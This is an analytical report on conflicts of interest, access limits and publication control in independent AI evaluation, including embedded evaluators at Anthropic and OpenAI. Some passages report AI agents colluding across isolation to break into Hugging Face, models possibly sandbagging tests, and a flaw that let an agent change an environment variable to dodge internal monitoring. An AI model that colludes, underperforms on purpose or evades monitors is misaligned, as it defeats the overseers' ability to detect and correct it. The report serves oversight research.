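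Epoch now lists OpenAI's funding on its website and commits to disclosing any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It says that before accepting a partner, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It has kept working with OpenAI and lists it as a partner on a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data. These disclosures let readers decide how much weight to give the conflict of interest, though they do not remove it.

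FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, so a misleading score was unlikely to endanger anyone. A similar arrangement for a bioweapons test would be more serious. The sample terms OpenAI published in November 2025 keep the agreement itself confidential, which suggests that evaluators still have to ask for the right to disclose.

### Pollution, bonds and Enron

There is much better evidence from other industries about what happens when a company chooses and pays its own inspector. The strongest is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

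The two-year trial covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them under the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports. The engineers revisited plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

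Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system failed mainly because of its incentives, not because a few firms were dishonest. However, the trial changed the choice of auditor, the source of payment and the chance of getting caught all at once, so we can't tell how much good a change in payment alone would have done.

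Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of whether payment affects findings. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had already made this change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower on average while investors paid for them. After issuers began paying, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

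Ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, in bonds that would bring in larger fees or had weaker credit. A general change in the economy would not easily explain this pattern, because it would have affected Moody's as well. The comparison is good evidence that the source of payment changed the ratings, though it doesn't prove that the earlier, lower ratings were more accurate.

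The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows that even the threat of ruin may not keep an inspector honest. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. A court convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm gave up auditing. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

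Enron's fees were a tiny fraction of Andersen's several billion dollars in revenue, so the firm would have been far better off losing the client. But the partners who handled the account had much more to gain from keeping Enron than their colleagues did. The repeat-business condition should therefore apply to the people who write a report as well as to their employer. An evaluator's reputation may be worth $10 million to the organisation, while the researcher who manages the relationship with a developer worries mainly about losing their project.

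### A simulation of evaluator capture

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a small October 2026 simulation of evaluator capture. It compares a normal evaluator with a company that earns money from the developers it ranks. Developers can pay the company to test several versions of a model and keep the best score. Paying customers also get early information about new tests.

The researchers ran two versions of this. In the first, developers followed simple fixed rules, and the researchers compared the two kinds of evaluator across 30 random starting points. The market became more concentrated when the evaluator sold its services, and the sum of squared market shares rose by 0.041. A difference that large would appear by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence. In the second version, language models made the developers' decisions, and the market became less concentrated, by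 0.029 on average.

The second result comes from only two seeds, far too few to show that language models behave differently from the rules or that capture reliably affects concentration. The researchers say that neither effect is established.

In both language-model runs, the gap between developers' scores and their customers' satisfaction was slightly larger, by 0.011 and 0.008. But the design is expected to produce an increase close to this, because keeping the best of several scores raises the result.

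The simulation also leaves out most of the repeat-business problem. The developer cannot switch to a rival evaluator, and the evaluator has no reputation to lose and never decides whether to soften a report. The simulation is therefore more relevant to leaderboards that sell extra attempts than to organisations such as METR or Apollo. The experiments in Gujarat and the bond market are much better evidence of how payment affects judgement.

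### How well the comparisons fit AI

Developers of frontier models, like the factories in Gujarat, can often choose who inspects them, and the public that relies on the reports usually doesn't pay for them. The incentive to soften findings may be stronger in AI in one respect, because a softened report is less likely to be exposed. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. Outsiders usually can't retest an unreleased model, and they often have no agreed limit to compare a result with.

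Most AI evaluation is voluntary, which has mixed effects. Gujarat's factories had to hire an auditor and seem mostly to have wanted a certificate. An AI developer that volunteers for evaluation is more likely to want the information, if only to avoid an embarrassing accident. But it can also stop inviting evaluators, which a factory could not do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

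Many evaluators also joined the field because they worry about AI, and they may care more about missing a danger than losing a contract. This probably offers real protection, but relying on it completely would be unwise, because the auditing firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat behaved differently when the rules changed. For-profit evaluators with investors to satisfy will probably resemble those firms more closely than today's nonprofits do.

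Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on AI evaluators. It would be difficult because evaluators have published only a modest number of reports on frontier models and rarely disclose their fees, whereas Jiang, Stanford and Xie could compare two agencies' ratings of many bonds. The evidence from other industries supports a fairly strong suspicion of arrangements in which the developer both chooses and pays the evaluator, but it doesn't allow us to estimate how many AI reports are too lenient, or by how much.

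### Whether donors create a dependence of their own

A nonprofit that refuses developers' money still has to persuade someone to renew its grants. Epoch's donor list shows how dependent a nonprofit can become on one funder. The donations listed with amounts total about $50 million since 2022, and about $48 million of that (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is lower because Epoch also earns money from clients, but no developer has nearly as much financial power over Epoch through donations.

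FAR.AI also names Coefficient Giving as a principal supporter, along with Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The last two are also among Epoch's and METR's supporters. METR's funders look more varied. They include The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that backed METR in 2024. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the group includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and the other projects it chose that year ranged from school meals to coral reefs. Donors with such broad interests are unlikely to care much whether METR's reports are alarming.

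Donors who are mainly worried about AI may find an alarming result more exciting than a reassuring one and be quicker to fund the team that produced it. An evaluator who relies on them would have an incentive to exaggerate risks, the opposite of the incentive created by developers' fees. There isn't much sign of this at METR, which agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR also found that programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them, a result that wouldn't help someone trying to raise the alarm about runaway progress.

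Philanthropic money isn't always separate from the industry either. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Tallinn is a major backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences. They may since have sold or given away some of their shares, and they presumably fund safety work because they want AI to go well. But an evaluator with grants from all three sources can't assume its donors are indifferent to how Anthropic performs.

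Dependence on donors seems less harmful than dependence on developers. A donor doesn't decide which unreleased models an evaluator may see, and usually has no launch that bad findings could delay. But a donor's influence on which risks evaluators study is harder to notice in any single report. An evaluator can honestly describe everything it tested and still never apply for money to test risks that its donors would find uninteresting.

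## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

Even an evaluator well funded by neutral donors needs evidence that only the developer can supply, and often needs the developer's permission to publish its findings.

### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

People often describe access as more or less "deep", but different kinds of access answer different questions.

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What remains uncertain |
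|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released product refuses dangerous requests | What the model could do without those refusals |
| Unreleased version | Whether there is a problem while the developer can still delay the launch | Whether the final version will behave the same way |
| Version without safeguards | How capable the underlying model is | How well the safeguards work, unless the evaluator also has the protected version |
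| Reasoning traces (what a model writes to itself while working) | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it failed on purpose | Any reasoning the model doesn't write down |
| Internals (the weights and the activity inside the model) | Whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it | What the activity means, since methods for reading it are still immature |
| Training records | How a behaviour arose, and whether test questions leaked into the training data | Whether the records are complete |
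| Staff | How the developer chose its evidence, and whether it follows its own procedures | What employees don't know or are afraid to say |

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. An evaluator tests the public version, which solves five tasks out of 100, and this seems to confirm the claim. The version without safeguards solves 60, so the model is quite capable, and the public's safety depends on whether attackers can get round the refusals. The score of 60 would be too low if reasoning traces from the 40 failures showed that the model had noticed the test and given up early. It would be too high if training records showed that the model had already seen 20 of the tasks. An evaluator without these kinds of access could run the public test correctly and still misjudge the model's hacking ability.

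By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors the models it intends to release, and it gives deeper access when it thinks an evaluation requires it. Evaluators who tested GPT-5 on hacking and biology got versions both with and without safeguards, so they could tell whether the model was unable to do a task or was refusing to do it. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results. Where needed, it agreed not to retain evaluators' data, which helps keep private test questions out of a later model's training.

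Evaluators have gained better access to models' reasoning. All four companies in METR's risk exercise of early 2026 let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. Training records seem harder to get. METR proposed in July 2026 that outsiders who investigate an incident should find out how the behaviour arose in training, but the terms of its Hugging Face investigation, agreed a day later, left this out. Developers also closely guard their models' architectures. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic's later agreement with METR, though otherwise fairly generous, excludes them.

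### How long evaluators get

A short deadline can make good access almost useless. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless". According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and the shorter periods applied to both staff and outside groups.

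These sources were anonymous, and one unusually long test period is not an ideal baseline. OpenAI also said that automation had made its testing faster. But the evidence from 2026 suggests that outside evaluators still have very little time before a release. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of the 20 that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, and he expects the problem to get worse.

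Losing one day of access can matter more than it seems because some of the work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose an evaluator needs three days to connect its software, check that the tests run properly and write up the results. Five days of access then leave two for testing, and four days leave one, so a 20% cut in access halves the testing time. With 20 days of access, the evaluator would have 17 for testing, and losing one would matter much less.

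Evaluators have had more time when they were not testing ahead of a launch. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR published the results in March 2026. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI, and METR published those results in October. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

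This suggests that the launch schedule causes much of the problem. An evaluator can't start until there is a model to test, and its findings can't affect the release if they arrive afterwards. A developer that won't delay a launch could provide an earlier checkpoint. The evaluator would have more time but would be testing a less finished model, so it would also need a few days with the final model to check whether anything important had changed.

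### The contract terms OpenAI published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The agreements give OpenAI a great deal of control over what the assessors can say.

The publication clause lets an evaluator use its own work for non-commercial research, teaching and academic papers. The evaluator may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and must submit anything it wants to publish to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's reply and lists no grounds for refusal. OpenAI could therefore stop a report by never replying, or make it much less useful by replying after the launch.

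The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, all their outputs, and any work the evaluator creates or discovers by using those models. If a team tests an unreleased model, its own table of scores counts as OpenAI's confidential information.

A model counts as unreleased if the developer has not released it by the day the evaluator proposes to publish. This is fairly reasonable for an ordinary launch, since the evaluator could wait until the product is on sale. But the definition includes separate versions and snapshots of a model, and developers normally don't release the version without safeguards. Results from that version could remain confidential after the launch, even though they are the best evidence of what the model can do.

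The same problem arises when a developer shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Under these terms, any results from outside evaluators would stay confidential because the model never became public. An evaluator might persuade a company to cancel a dangerous release and then be unable to publish the evidence.

A separate confidentiality clause allows evaluators to use information about OpenAI's business and technology, as well as their own work, only for services to OpenAI. Read strictly, this could stop a for-profit evaluator from using what it learned from OpenAI's model to test a competitor's. The publication clause restores some rights to use the work in research, but not commercially.

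Another excerpt contains several exceptions. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. Two years is a long time in this field, as OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. Researchers may also publish non-commercial results from an already public version. They may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

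These exceptions may not apply to every evaluator. The publication clause refers to a "Supplier" and the exceptions refer to a "Researcher", so the excerpts probably come from at least two agreements. None of the excerpts lets an evaluator warn a government about an urgent danger on its own initiative, though the full contracts or the law might.

### OpenAI's reasons for reviewing reports

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidentiality is a valid concern because a company will share more with an evaluator that can keep secrets, and because small organisations are attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

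Accuracy is a good reason too. Outsiders who work quickly with unfamiliar systems make mistakes, and the developer may be the only one able to spot them. A false claim that a model can build a weapon could frighten the public and damage the company.

Both reasons justify letting OpenAI read a draft, but neither requires a veto over the whole report. The company could protect a secret by asking the evaluator to remove the relevant passage. It could correct an error by sending comments and, if the evaluator still disagreed, publishing a reply. A veto is riskier because even an honest reviewer may look harder for faults in a critical report than in a flattering one, as with the rechecking of test results.

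As evidence of openness, OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that it reviewed before publication. These reports show that evaluators can get substantial work approved. But OpenAI doesn't say how many reports it rejected or never answered, so readers can't tell from the list how often its veto prevents publication.

### What selective approval hides

Suppose evaluators finish ten reports on a developer's models, four of them unfavourable, and the developer withholds two of those four. The public sees eight reports, two of them unfavourable, so the unfavourable share falls from 40% to 25% even though every published report is accurate.

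More generally, if *u* is the true share of unfavourable reports and *w* is the share of those that the developer withholds, the public sees an unfavourable share of

u(1 − w) / (1 − uw)

If the developer withheld three of the four unfavourable reports instead of two, the public would see one in seven, or about 14%.

Readers can't infer the true share of unfavourable reports from the published ones without knowing how many reports the developer withheld. When two of eight published reports are unfavourable, the true share could be 25% if the developer withheld nothing, or about 57% (eight of 14) if it withheld six unfavourable reports.

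A public list of every evaluation started would help a lot, even without results. If the list had ten entries but only eight reports appeared, readers would know the true share was between 20% and 40%, depending on what the missing two contained. They could also ask the developer why those two were missing.

METR's terms for its early-2026 risk exercise were better in one respect. The four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. But any company could have left silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

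The companies also had the right to redact specified information from a report, so METR puts a statement at the top of its reports saying whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, because a developer that cuts something essential risks having METR say so publicly. However, METR has to judge what is important. In the risk exercise, redactions removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, but METR did not consider the loss serious enough to mention in the statement.

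### How evaluators come to censor themselves

A developer may never need to use its veto. An evaluator that hopes to test next year's models doesn't know which criticisms would stop the developer from inviting it back, so it removes a few that seem unnecessary, and the developer approves the draft without changes. Each cut may be easy to defend, but nearly all of them make the developer look better.

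Softening reports can distort the public record more than withholding them does. In the earlier example, suppose the evaluators soften two of the four unfavourable reports until they seem neutral, and the developer approves all ten. The public then sees two unfavourable reports out of ten, or 20%, compared with 25% when the developer withheld two. A list of evaluations would not reveal the problem, because no report is missing.

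METR challenged few of the redactions in its risk exercise. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a poorly supported claim is often good editing. It becomes self-censorship if the evaluator would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered the company. Avoiding comparisons between companies seems more harmful. A customer or regulator would want to know which of four companies monitors its AI agents worst, and a company that expected to come last would have a strong reason to improve.

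An evaluator can also hold back for reasons other than self-interest. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR wrote that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had affected its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. The worry is sensible, because a devastating report could lead companies to refuse further investigations. A more principled or better-funded evaluator would therefore face much the same pressure, which would ease only if developers could not withdraw access so easily.

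### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR.

They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for two more on 5 August and another two on 15 August, making six in total. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

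The agreement limited the evaluators to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is fair, but its answer is the most likely of the seven to partly excuse the agents.

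The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, whether the company's planned fixes were adequate or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The public needs this information to judge whether something similar will happen again, because an accurate account of what the agents did in one week in July only partly answers that question.

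The investigators couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable security measure, but it prevented the simplest experiment, which was to put the model in a similar situation with one detail changed and see whether it behaved differently.

They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set is bound to contain mostly agents that joined the attack, so it can't show how many stayed out. METR raised concerns about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and on the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board for coordination. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to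 transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

That was a good check, and it would not have happened if the investigation had ended after two days. The extra visits also corrected the investigators' mistaken belief that a label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

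Three people could not read everything in six days, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

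GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models whose agents had taken part in the incident. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have made their behaviour seem more innocent. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but could not rule this out. A model from another company could have provided a useful check, but OpenAI would probably have been very reluctant to send its secret records to a competitor's system.

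OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. A private version included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

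Critics thought the terms were too restrictive. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. People inside OpenAI had also disagreed about the terms. According to The Wall Street Journal, vice president Mia Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while safety researcher Tomek Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

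METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also said it wanted to encourage other companies, which is a reason to discount the praise a little. Still, OpenAI let METR publish its finding that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that around 700 had joined the attack. The terms evidently allowed very bad news about the agents, but they kept the investigators from judging OpenAI's response.

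### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Korbak became OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026.

The dismissals followed a search for a leak. In September, the technology publication The Information had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said that investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of The Information's story. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the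 encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described publicly. They said the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

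Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. He told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing his draft.

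Korbak gave a similar account in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

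Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the former employees have an interest in defending themselves. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might have permission to talk to an evaluator, share slightly more than the company intended and believe that this was part of the job. The leak gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to investigate, but it doesn't explain why, by their account, the company told two of the three so little about what they had done wrong.

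The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Evaluators can only request documents or datasets they know about, and employees are often the people who can tell them what exists. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke to nine researchers in some depth and asked how OpenAI had built the datasets. The data METR worked with directly did not include about 18.8 million other entries from the message board's records. An OpenAI researcher helped METR examine those entries and confirm that they did not look like intentional messages between agents.

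Suppose an evaluator interviews nine employees, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning an important problem that the evaluator had not asked about. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

If fear reduces each interviewee's chance of mentioning the problem to 2%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it in nine interviews falls to about 17%. The evaluator could still truthfully report that the staff had cooperated.

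There is some evidence of such fear, mostly from the three former employees. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with such groups. The former employees also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI has not done so, and it signed a further agreement with METR in November.

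Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The rules could name the approved channels and the forbidden topics, so that employees would know whether they could safely answer an evaluator's question. Developers would also benefit, because they could punish a real leak without making other employees wonder whether an ordinary conversation might get them fired.

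## Evaluators who work inside the developers' offices

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has a desk at the developer, uses some of its internal systems and talks to its staff. METR tried this on a small scale in 2026, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in the summer. By mid-November both companies had announced longer programmes, on very different terms.

### What an evaluator can check from inside

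The fullest case for the practice is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which the AI governance research organisation GovAI published on 21 September. It proposes giving evaluators access to the same systems, people and documents as the company's own risk assessors. Most outside testers only send questions or tasks to a model over a remote connection. This can show what the model can do, but not what permissions it has inside the company or who monitors it.

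If a developer says that it monitors everything its AI agents do on its own computers, an outsider can only read the claim and ask for supporting documents. An embedded evaluator can run an agent and see whether its actions appear in the logs, then have it do something forbidden and see whether the monitor raises a flag. If the monitor does, the evaluator can find out whether anyone read the flag and what they did about it. A failure at any of these points would make the claim misleading, even if the monitor worked well in a laboratory test.

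METR found a failure of this kind at Anthropic in March. An agent could change a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) and cause the software to misclassify its activity, making the monitor much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester with the same model and unlimited time would probably have missed it, because the flaw was not in the model.

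Charnock and colleagues expect other benefits. Evaluators on site can ask a follow-up question the same afternoon, compare what managers tell them with what they see, and test whether a fix works. If an incident happens, they already have a contract and know the systems. Working on site can also be more secure than remote access, because the developer doesn't have to send sensitive material or passwords over the internet.

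Evaluators on site may overhear information unrelated to their work. The paper suggests escorts, company laptops, activity logs and checks on what evaluators take away. These measures protect secrets, but they also let the developer see which files an evaluator opens and so where the inquiry is heading. The paper says less about this problem than about leaks.

Developers also worry that an evaluator's notes could be used against them in court. In a similar case, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report after a data breach. While embedding is voluntary, a company can avoid this legal risk by refusing to take part.

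The paper recommends that evaluators first examine how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents, and whether the models have aims their developers did not intend. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give its reasons, and unresolved concerns would go to its board.

### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

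Other industries have used resident inspectors for decades. American nuclear plants must give federal inspectors on-site office space and immediate access, and plant employees may not announce an inspector's arrival. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to this, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

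Some restrictions that look suspicious at an AI company are normal in nuclear and bank inspections. Charnock and colleagues note that a country can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets, and can send someone to accompany those it accepts. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the bank's systems but not alter them. So a developer that vets individual evaluators and supplies their laptops isn't necessarily trying to obstruct them.

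The larger difference is that bank examiners have legal power. A bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings or invite a gentler examiner next year, but an AI company can do both with its evaluators. American law also makes certain senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised, whereas an AI evaluator is bound only by the rules in its own contract.

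Legal power doesn't guarantee that supervisors stay independent of the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too readily to the banks, and some of the people he interviewed spoke of regulatory capture. Unlike METR's staff, those supervisors had public salaries and legal authority.

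### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe this as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed more general support.

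Evaluators quickly tried to define what these promises should mean. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than 100 people set out five conditions:

- Evaluators control their own reports, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
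- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to short and narrow redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Developers don't retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories lead organisations that could win this work, so they had an interest in promoting it. But the letter's conditions would exclude some profitable arrangements. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the deal with Accenture and its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, under a partnership that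 dates from December 2025 according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and this seems hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition.

Negotiations then became difficult. On 15 October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* repeated the agency's report from earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

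### The two programmes compared

Anthropic announced its terms that day. OpenAI announced its own on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, had already described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. "Not reported" in the table marks points that press coverage does not cover, though the contracts may well address them.

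| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | METR, with six staff; SecureBio and Faculty, with less access | Apollo Research, with six staff; METR; Transluce; Goodfire |
| For how long? | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
| What do they assess? | METR: risks, incidents and safety practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | Apollo: whether models could covertly work against OpenAI. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's own behaviour tests. Goodfire: the inner workings of models |
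| Which systems can they reach? | METR: roughly those open to Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and documents, which differ by assessor |
| Which staff can they reach? | Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR | Apollo and Transluce: staff whom OpenAI has approved. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
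| Who approves participants? | Anthropic chooses the organisations; its approval of individuals is not reported | OpenAI chooses the organisations and approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment for risk assessments. Anthropic pays Accenture. SecureBio: not reported | METR takes no payment for risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for the pilot. Apollo and Goodfire: not reported |
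| Who controls publication? | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models. Apollo will publish two reports, and Goodfire some findings |
| What can the developer redact? | Narrow categories under the October terms, but any non-public information in METR's November report | Confidential or other non-public information |
| What happens in a dispute? | METR can publicly question a redaction | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
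| What are the conflict rules? | Evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it; cooling-off periods not reported | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is starting in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Those in the third tier, so far only METR, have similar publication rights and nearly as much access as an employee.

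Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make everything public because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, the company shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust the evaluator on points they can't check.

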